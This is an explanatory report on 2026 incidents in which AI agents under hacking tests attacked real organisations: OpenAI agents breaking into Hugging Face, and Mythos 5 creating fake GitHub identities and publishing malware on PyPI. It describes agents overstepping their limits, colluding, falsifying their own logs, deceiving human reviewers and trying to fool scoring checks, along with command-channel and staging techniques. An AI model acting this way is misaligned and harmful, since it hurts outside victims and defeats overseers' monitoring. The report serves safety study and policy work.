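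Nobody has publicly identified the customer. Jingxuan He, one of CyberGym's researchers, told Bloomberg that developers use several versions of the test. He did not know who had set this one up but said it had not been done securely, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. The customer may have wanted colleagues to use the application without logging in, as visitors to mybinder.org can, but mybinder.org has staff who watch for abuse.

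### Storage, commands and results

The agents kept their files on a different platform. On the evening of 9 July they found the password to someone's account there in a public archive of pasted text, and 45 minutes later they uploaded their first file to the account. Until 13 July they used it as a staging base, where they stored answers from other services, more stolen credentials and harmful files for their attacks on Hugging Face and on OpenAI's package store.

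OpenAI calls the platform "Organization 1" and says only that it stores software packages and container images. The description fits Docker Hub, where Swarm traces found that agents had uploaded images, but OpenAI has not confirmed that Docker Hub is Organization 1. OpenAI found no sign of harm to the platform beyond the use of this one account. The uploads probably looked like those of a customer who had entered the right password.

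The agents used Hugging Face's own public datasets as a command channel. Once they could run code on Hugging Face's machines, they installed a program that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new instructions and uploaded the results to the same place, so they did not have to contact the captured machines directly. The botnet that Jose Nazario found on Twitter in 2009 used a public website in much the same way, but its infected computers belonged to people unconnected with Twitter. Because Hugging Face owned both the captured machines and the website, the program's visits would have been even harder to tell from normal work.

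The agents also used public datasets to move stolen files. One agent encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive of CyberGym material, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset, where other agents could fetch them.

The agents relied partly on paste sites and webhooks to collect results. A paste site stores text at an address that can be shared. A webhook service provides a temporary address and records whatever is sent there, so programmers can check that a new program sends the right messages. noze reports that Hugging Face considered a webhook service the main command channel, with more than a hundred addresses that the agents used once each. OpenAI identifies the dataset as the main channel. Different groups could have used different channels, since hundreds of agents were at work, and Hugging Face noticed early on that the channel kept moving.

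The agents used several other free tools. A screenshot service opened pages for them on its own machines, much as urlquery did for the research agents. When the agents could not send traffic out directly, they relayed it through a demo space on Hugging Face. Research agents had also used a demo space as a relay in May.

They also stored pieces of code in a link shortener, which replaces long web addresses with short ones. Swarm traces puts the number of links at almost a million. The researchers reassembled more than 80,000 programs and files from them, many of which would have been hard to recognise from any one link. Shortening a link costs the service almost nothing, so it had little reason to limit how many a visitor could make.

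TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) counts compromised accounts on four services. Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's August report describes only two outside services in detail: the Modal customer's application and Organization 1. The paste sites, webhook services and link shortener do not belong in that count, because the agents used them as any visitor could.

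### Inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found access tokens belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Early the next morning, a Saturday, agents uploaded a malicious dataset, and Hugging Face's machines exposed some of their own passwords while processing it. That afternoon the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one machine to having administrator rights over several groups of machines. By the end they had run code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and copied four of Hugging Face's private source code repositories. They also changed one of these repositories and started an automatic test on a build server, which contacted an outside address. Miners had once started build servers by proposing changes to other people's projects, but the agents had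 already broken in. They withdrew their proposal without changing any software that Hugging Face publishes.

The application on Modal, which a third party had put online to test code, had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal machines at first. The agents later stole credentials for Hugging Face's private network and used them to connect the application. According to noze, they could then reach 181 devices from it.

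Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze gives 3,779 actions for the first day, when the agents were setting up their base, and 1,135 for the second. The number rose to 7,677 on 11 July, when the agents got into Hugging Face.

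This averages fewer than three actions a minute over the whole period, so a limit on processor time would probably not have stopped the agents.

Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. Failures mattered little because the agents could quickly try something else. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face noticed that whenever an agent gave the cloud system a destructive command, it asked only for a simulation of the result. The agents were evidently exploring what they could do rather than trying to cause damage.

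According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the intruders reached was five datasets that appeared to contain problems and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym. The intruders also read records of customers' searches. Hugging Face found no changes to public models, datasets or demo spaces.

### What Hugging Face and OpenAI could see

Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but noze reports that nobody rated the alerts serious enough or connected them in time. An AI system that sorts the company's alerts eventually connected them, and on 13 July the security team cut off the agents' access. Hugging Face later changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

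While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the application on Modal. These logs made the detailed reconstruction possible, because Hugging Face's own records covered only what had reached its systems. Much of the material was unreadable until investigators decoded it. An ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and tokens that they later recovered by decoding.

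Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked this analysis because the logs were full of attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model the system used.

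OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July one of its monitoring tools reported unusual activity connected with the package store. Investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym and then to the account at Organization 1, where they found credentials for Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also come across two other matching clues, the network name of OpenAI's package store and the same account at Organization 1. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

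Sharing files therefore helped expose the agents. If each agent had used a different storage account, OpenAI would have found less in any one place. PurpleUrchin's shared relay was a similar weakness. Even so, OpenAI took a week after the last recorded action to make the connection, and made it only because Hugging Face had published its findings and was available to answer.

The agents' short links, which were part of the evidence, had been publicly accessible for more than two months when the Swarm traces researchers found them while looking into something else. Hugging Face told the researchers that it knew the agents had used link shorteners but not about this list of links. It said that it had already seen the material in the list and had cancelled the exposed credentials in July.

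### What Modal's statement covers

Modal publicly confirmed its part in the case on 28 July, fifteen days after the intrusion ended. Bubna told Bloomberg that "Modal's platform wasn't compromised". OpenAI's report quotes a fuller statement that the company's "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way".

According to the statement, the agents took control of one customer's container but did not get from there into Modal's own systems or the work of other customers, whose code runs on the same platform. OpenAI, which has the agents' records, agrees, as do Wijk and colleagues, although the extent of the security damage was outside their inquiry. The evidence therefore does not support the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, unless the second company is the unnamed customer.

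Isolating a container does not control where it sends its traffic, as the student's Colab notebook showed. Modal's barriers could work perfectly while the application on its machines attacked Hugging Face. Bubna did not tell Bloomberg whether Modal monitors its customers' outgoing connections, or whether anyone there noticed this application during the four and a half days the agents used it.

Modal might have had trouble recognising the problem even if it had looked. Customers rent its machines to run software, and much of that software routinely contacts other websites. A program that fetches data from Hugging Face would be especially ordinary on a platform for AI developers. The connection to Hugging Face's private network was more unusual, but the agents were already inside by then.

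The customer was in a better position to notice because it knew what the application was for. CyberGym's users would normally submit attempts to trigger known software faults, whereas these visitors sent requests to unrelated services. But the customer would have had to check the logs to see the difference, and someone who leaves an application open without a login may also have stopped monitoring it.

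### From one agent to 700

Investigators at first described the intruder as a single agent. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote of an "autonomous AI agent system". Its timeline of 27 July, written once it knew the source, described "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models" (quoted by skybrian on a discussion site in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*). News reports also described a single agent, as did *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, in which the security company HiddenLayer examined more than 500 files that the intruders had left in public storage.

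The application on Modal probably helped make the attack look to Hugging Face much like the work of one persistent intruder moving from step to step. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from logs on one machine, through which many agents had sent their commands. The agents also shared passwords and tools, so one could continue where another had stopped.

OpenAI could see the separate test runs behind that activity. In August it described the agents' message boards at the Black Hat security conference, and on 26 August METR and Redwood published figures. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them found the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

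METR and Redwood count each run of a model as an agent, with its own task and record of its actions, while Hugging Face used the word for the whole operation. That difference explains part of the jump from one agent to 700. Investigators also learned that the agents, which were supposed to work alone, had organised themselves.

An agent with an unsolvable task posted the first request for help on the board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and written over a thousand messages. They divided up the work and agreed on ways to avoid interfering with each other's work, though these did not always prevent conflicts. One agent acted as coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

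When the attack on Hugging Face began, most of the agents stopped their earlier work. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent soon took part, some perhaps only briefly. Activity peaked on 11 July both on the board and in the logs that Hugging Face recovered. The two records come from different sources, so the match supports both reconstructions.

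Dividing the 17,613 actions by the 700 agents would not give a valid average per agent, because the count includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the agents also worked through OpenAI's package store and other public tools. Similarly, the 70,000 messages and files cover only one of the agents' message boards.

Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July because their test runs ended. METR and Redwood do not know why so many ended at once. The attack continued with fewer agents until Hugging Face shut them out the next day.

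### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. OpenAI similarly says that the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. The five datasets the agents reached fit this account. METR and Redwood, who read the agents' reasoning as well as their messages, came to a different conclusion.

Some of ExploitGym's tasks appear to be impossible because the weakness that the agent has to exploit cannot be exploited, which the test's developers did not intend. An agent could not solve such a task by stealing a solution, because there would be none to steal. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group.

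Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had also worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scoring system would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the scoring system worked, so that they could deceive it.

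The agents broke into another company to get around a check on how they had obtained their flags. As far as METR and Redwood could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Research agents had similarly disguised their requests to a United Nations website to avoid a filter that did not exist.

Swarm traces adds some support to METR and Redwood's explanation. It found that agents had searched Hugging Face's internal messages, a place someone might look for scoring details, for information about their evaluation. The agents could also have been looking for solutions, since some had tasks that were merely difficult and a stolen solution would have helped.

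The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. Unlike people who mine cryptocurrency on free accounts for profit, they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

OpenAI's report says that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. METR and Redwood found that by 13 July the agents had not discovered a general way to fool the scoring system. The agents got into Hugging Face and copied private files, but found little in them that helped with the scoring.

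### The limits of the inquiry

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned only the first visit, of two days, but OpenAI invited them back to answer questions about the data and correct gaps in it. They revised their findings substantially each time. By the end they had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and the contents of the main message board.

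They could not read all of this themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and classify much of it, although they considered AI agents "often-unreliable" for the purpose. Some of their percentages are therefore estimates that could change with a different method. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the intrusion. They report no sign that it shielded other agents, but they found that it had missed some cases of tampering.

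The records were not entirely trustworthy, because the agents had developed a way to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the records contained such false entries. All the false entries that the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators acknowledge that more careful falsification would have been harder to spot. The agents made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, so the evidence about their motives is stronger than the evidence about some of their actions.

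OpenAI set the inquiry's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records came from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine how the agents had learned this behaviour in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well it had handled its own investigation. They also did not examine whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. They could not run new experiments on the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

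OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say they pointed out any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they chose some of their wording partly to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators, though they stand by their findings.

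## Test agents that opened their own accounts

In two more cases that became public in the summer of 2026, agents taking hacking tests opened their own accounts at services for programmers. Both cases involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5. By contrast, PurpleUrchin's operators used software to get past hosts' sign-up checks, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used passwords and tokens that other people had exposed.

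### False identities on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, tests how well new models can break into computers. It gives an agent a simulated network, called a cyber range, and asks it to find a piece of data hidden in it. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 of these runs, with seven models on two ranges. In 10 of them, agents took action against real people and organisations on the internet between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI counted 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

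AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which means they did not escape from a closed environment. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outside systems and people alone, because it had not thought such instructions necessary.

In the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, an agent searched the web for words connected with its fictional network. According to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*, chance matches led it to two software developers and a public project unrelated to the test. The agent concluded that a machine in the range would install the project's next release, so it decided to get malicious code into that release, which required a GitHub account.

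*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), reproduces a summary that the agent wrote during the run to keep track of its work. According to the summary, GitHub had suspended the agent's first two accounts immediately, but the third was still working. The summary is not GitHub's record, but the agent had no obvious reason to invent the suspensions.

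The agent then proposed a bug fix that contained hidden malware. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and posted a warning. Reuters (2026) reports that Demir was looking for projects to contribute to after being turned down for more than 20 internships. The agent denied the accusation and opened another account as "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, who vouched for the code. It timed the two accounts' comments to look unrelated.

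Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". After checking with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, Demir stood by the warning, and the project's creator rejected the change. A member of the public, apparently Demir, had also run the code in an isolated container. This briefly gave the agent control of the container but no passwords.

At least two of the agent's accounts had therefore passed GitHub's sign-up checks and lasted long enough to take part in a public argument. GitHub later suspended them under its rules on deception and hacking. AISI discovered the run on 28 July because its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

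### One account, several agents

Another Mythos 5 run made much heavier use of GitHub. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* lists 145 projects, 33 software releases and four organisations, which are shared accounts for teams. The agent obtained computing as well as storage from GitHub. Code from the projects ran in at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, a GitHub service that checks whether a project's components need updating. AISI found no evidence that the code had escaped from the containers.

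The agent also left an access token for its account in a public place. Agents in other runs, which AISI had isolated from one another, found the token and took control of the account without having to pass a sign-up check. They used one of its projects as a message board and left instructions for later agents.

GitHub eventually suspended this account too. According to Gooding, the agent appealed the suspension while posing as a human. Hosts offer appeals because automatic systems sometimes suspend honest users. An agent can write a persuasive letter with almost no effort, so a host that wants to keep agents out cannot decide an appeal on the letter alone.

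### Malware on a package index

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. Four of the six had attacked the same company, so the runs made up three incidents.

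Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests for AI developers, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as severe.

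In one of the incidents, Mythos 5's plan for reaching its fictional target was to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install most Python software. Publishing there requires an account. Several identity and payment checks at other services stopped the agent, but it eventually found another way to register.

The agent spent most of the session getting the package published. It settled on its plan within its first 70 actions and published the package at about action 1,400. PurpleUrchin's operators earned almost nothing from each account, so they could not have put this much effort into one. The agent needed just one account and could keep trying for as long as the test ran.

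PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages to look for malware. One company's scanner leaked its login details, and the agent used them to get into the company's database.

Like hosts of shared public compute, the security companies isolated strangers' code from their other systems, but at least one scanner held useful credentials and let the code send them out. PyPI quickly removed the package, but the agent was preparing another one when its session ended.

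### How much the checks achieved

GitHub stopped the AISI agent twice, and other services stopped the Anthropic agent several times. Each agent kept trying until it had a working account. The checks delayed the agents, but a test that runs for a day or more leaves plenty of time to retry.

These two cases cannot show how often sign-up checks fail against agents. Investigators noticed them because something harmful followed. An agent that tried to register, failed and went back to its task would have left little to report.

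The totals do not give a failure rate either. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 include every kind of unsanctioned action, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Anthropic's six out of 141,006 is far lower, but most of its hacking tests run without an internet connection, so an agent cannot sign up for an account in them.

Willison (2026) has collected reports of similar accidents at Google and Meta, also in tests run by Irregular, but none mentions an agent opening a new account. Google's Gemini got in by guessing passwords in one case and by using credentials it found in a public code repository in two others. Meta's Muse Spark exploited a weakness in another company's system.

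A form that asks for more information may be harder for an agent to complete. Willison quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them. The agents may not have been trying to complete them, so this is weak evidence that a longer form stops agents.

### Simulated tests of the same behaviour

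Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether other models would act as Mythos 5 had. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent has a hacking task and a record of failed attempts to solve it. Another AI model simulates the outside world's response to each of the agent's actions, so nothing reaches a real website.

The researchers tracked how far each agent went, from looking into an outside project, to creating a fake identity, to trying to influence a human reviewer, to attempting to deliver malicious code. They also read the agents' written reasoning to find out why some stopped.

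| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
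| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work, so GPT-5.5 might behave worse where the obstacles were weaker. A host's sign-up checks may be the main thing that prevents abuse by a model like GPT-5.5.

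The low figure for Opus 4.8 is also misleading. It created a fake identity in 27% of its runs, more than three times as often as it tried to deliver malicious code. The model reasons at great length, and in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it can handle before the test ended. Järviniemi and colleagues think it would have gone further in a longer test.

The scenarios measure whether a model is willing to open a false account, but they don't reliably show whether it could, because a model invents the simulated sign-up checks and may make them stricter or looser than real ones. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on opening a GitHub account because of a simulated CAPTCHA, though it had opened one on the real GitHub at the third attempt. To measure how well real checks work, researchers would need a host's permission to test them or a faithful copy of its sign-up system.

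Some models also suspected that the scenarios were not real. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models often guessed that the scenario was a test of their conduct, while Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. The newer models may therefore have done better partly because they recognised the test.

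Anthropic got much higher figures for two of the same models in its own simulations. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, and Mythos 5 did so in about 80%. Anthropic's task could not be solved within the rules, which probably explains much of the difference. Because the results depend so much on the set-up, they do not predict how often a model would open a false account in everyday use.

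### Test conditions and ordinary use

In both cases, the agents had instructions to hack something and the developers' usual filters were off. The public does not normally encounter these conditions. Anthropic later tested the filters it ships with a released model, Claude Fable 5, and found that they would have blocked the three incidents it had examined closely. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

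Those filters screen for hacking, and asking an assistant to open an account is an ordinary request. A filter could have stopped the PyPI agent when it wrote or published its malware, but might not have been triggered while the agent was only filling in forms. Anthropic's finding therefore applies more to the attacks than to the sign-ups that came before them.

AISI had also mistakenly prohibited the intended way into the network in its instructions for the two most serious runs, so the agents had reason to think that no permitted solution existed. The mistake does not explain all the attacks, because some agents attacked outsiders even when their instructions were correct.

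Anthropic's agents had been told they were in a simulation. In July, Anthropic treated this as the main explanation for the incidents, which it called closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September, it had changed its view of Mythos 5. It showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

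PyPI's registration page provided some of that evidence. When the agent reached its bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One step later, it noted that publishing malware on the real PyPI would be wrong, then decided that the internet was probably simulated and continued.

Anthropic replayed the run up to that point and asked the model why it was continuing. The model answered that registering a throwaway account was not itself harmful, and that it would stop if it met identity verification that looked genuine. But in the original run, when the agent met identity checks it could not pass, it looked for others it could pass.

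Järviniemi and colleagues tried something similar with the GitHub case, rewriting the agent's summary to make it increasingly clear that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. Even with 16 such changes, Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 replays, although it usually admitted when asked that this would harm somebody. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25. The agent already had its GitHub account when these replays began, so they don't show whether a clear rule at the start would have kept it from signing up.

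In Anthropic's experiments, the model stopped in 90% of replays when the latest message it received reminded it to touch only the systems named in its task. When the same reminder came three steps earlier, the model stopped in only 40%. Rules shown once on a sign-up page may therefore have little influence on an agent that keeps working for hours afterwards.

Outside of tests, there is much less evidence of agents opening their own accounts. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent, Kai Gritun, whose GitHub account dates from 1 February 2026. Within two weeks it had proposed 103 changes across 95 projects and was emailing maintainers to ask for paid work. Maintainers accepted several of the changes. TechNadu says that the agent created the account, but a person could have completed the sign-up and handed it over,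 in which case GitHub's checks would have approved a real person.

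## Who has to stop it: tenants, hosts, developers and the law

Four parties could have interrupted the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The tenant who published the code-testing application could have required a login. Modal, the host, could have restricted or noticed the application's outbound traffic. OpenAI, the developer, could have contained its agents better or stopped them sooner. Hugging Face, the target, could have responded faster to its own alerts. The parties' accounts of the events largely agree, but that agreement does not determine which of them should have a duty to act next time.

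### The tenant and the host

Modal put the responsibility on its customer, saying that leaving such an application open is "never the default". It advises customers to require a login, accept connections only from known addresses and limit outbound access to what the application needs. Hugging Face accepted this account and, according to Fortune, edited its report to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal.

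The tenant could have prevented the misuse most easily, because a program that tests submitted code seldom needs to contact other websites. Blocking outbound access would have stopped people from using the application as a relay, even if it required no login.

A tenant has little reason to prevent this abuse, because the damage falls on someone else. The anonymous customer in this case has not even been embarrassed. A host can offer advice, but tenants may not read it.

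A host can protect many targets with one decision. Hugging Face's limits on demo spaces, for example, apply regardless of the tenant's intent. A host could go further and block outbound access for any application published without a login, unless the tenant requests that access. The host could do this without reading traffic or guessing at motives.

Closer monitoring is harder to justify, because customers would not want the host to examine every connection, and small hosts lack the staff to investigate alerts. Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that the security gap was in the customer's code, but that does not explain why an application open to the public could also connect to any address on the internet.

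Modal's note describes existing controls and announces no new ones. That July, GitHub introduced its approval check for suspicious build jobs because of account thieves, not AI agents.

### The developer

OpenAI could see the agents' instructions, written reasoning and messages to one another, while Modal and Hugging Face could see only part of the resulting traffic. OpenAI was also the only party that could stop all the agents at once.

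OpenAI already had tools that might have prevented the attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company monitored agents' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the tests where the intrusion began. The company also measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that adding the standing instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

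OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. It could still have used a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff without affecting the measurement, because such a monitor does not make the agent worse at hacking.

Some commentators thought that talk of rogue AI obscured such ordinary omissions. Klonick (2026) argued in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that "self-serving hype" was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that many security experts said basic controls would have prevented many of the incidents. OpenAI's Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin both that the company's controls had been insufficient and that its models had improved faster than it expected.

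The main argument against relying on developers is that a host cannot know whose agents will use its service. OpenAI expects other models, including some that anyone can download, to match its own models' abilities soon. A person who runs a downloaded model on a private machine can switch off every safeguard without the model's developer ever knowing. An open application is as useful to that person's agent as it was to OpenAI's.

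OpenAI favours dividing the responsibility. Its October 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, asks governments to require developers, companies that run models for others, businesses that offer AI applications, and users to secure the systems they control. This suits OpenAI, which would share the burden with its customers. The proposal leaves a gap, because a company that only rents out machines for running code does not clearly belong to any of these groups.

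Cameron argues in *The five-day gap* that an organisation should govern the whole system through which a model can act, not just the model. In July, OpenAI could have secured its package store, but it could not have secured every open application beyond it.

### Training offline and stopping agents quickly

OpenAI made its first changes within weeks. It paused work that let its most advanced models run code or use the internet from its research machines, then decided job by job what could resume. It also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it watches.

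The new monitoring is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work. In July, more than two days passed between the agents' first use of the Modal application and their first commands on Hugging Face's machines, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough if the monitor had detected the problem.

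OpenAI described a more complete arrangement on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, three barriers separate a model from the internet: a restricted environment, a virtual machine around it, and a boundary around the whole group of computers. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways through these barriers.

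A central system called Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. It acts where the model produces text, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into an experiment. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that output also stops if the system itself fails. Most of the 35 seconds, and perhaps all of it, arises because the computers briefly store an earlier permission before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

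The 35 seconds are counted from when a person or program decides to act. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise got past a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI had introduced a 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts a month earlier, but it may not have classed this alert as one of them.

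OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. A training job now stops automatically if OpenAI's monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. Removing the human decision probably saves far more time than cutting the 35 seconds to zero would.

These measures apply to research. Before a release, OpenAI's staff use new models for ordinary work, with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI tests the models before this internal use and monitors them during it, but calls the move to internal use a large change in risk. Outside hosts will therefore continue to receive traffic from unreleased models.

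### The target

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters and sped up its alerts. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible.

Any large website has to expect attacks, so it is reasonable to ask targets to respond to their own alerts, but much less reasonable to make them the main line of defence. Each target would have to prepare separately for mistakes made elsewhere, and a small statistics office cannot have security staff on call at weekends. A target can complain to the host whose machine is attacking it, but only after noticing the attack.

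Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thought the developer should help pay for defences. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build them, and for the full details of the attack so that others could study it. OpenAI published a technical report a month later.

### Whether US computer-crime law applies

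In August, Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the intrusion with the Morris worm, which a graduate student, Robert Morris, released in 1988. The worm copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. Morris said it was an experiment, but a court convicted him.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Morris wrote and released his worm to enter other people's computers. The appeal court held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to gain access, but not that he meant to cause damage. OpenAI's experiment also got out of hand, but the company had tried to keep its agents away from other people's computers.

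Most of the relevant offences require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence is to "knowingly hack a website", and that the law on hacking by AI remains unclear. Lawyers writing for Mondaq also said that the offence requires intent, and that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

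In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way round this difficulty. One clause covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They argue that a company could be reckless if it switches off a model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software and leaves it with some internet access.

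That argument addresses only the damage, for which recklessness is enough. The clause also requires the access to be intentional. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court either that the agents' intentions count as the company's or that starting the test was intentional access to Hugging Face. US courts hold companies responsible for crimes their employees commit at work, but Cohen and colleagues say no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

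The other case they cite has the same limitation. In 2021 a court in Georgia allowed a claim against Porsche to proceed over a remote software update that had allegedly damaged a customer's car. Porsche had deliberately sent the update to the car, even though it had not meant to cause any damage.

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases in which someone "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". Cohen and colleagues think this increases the risk for companies that test agents with fewer safeguards. The order may well lead to more investigations, but an order about priorities cannot change what a prosecutor has to prove.

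In a civil claim for negligence, Hugging Face would not need to prove intent, but it would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to a paper, co-written by OpenAI staff, that introduced the hacking test ExploitGym. In the paper's experiments, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 did not count because the model had exploited a different weakness from the one assigned.

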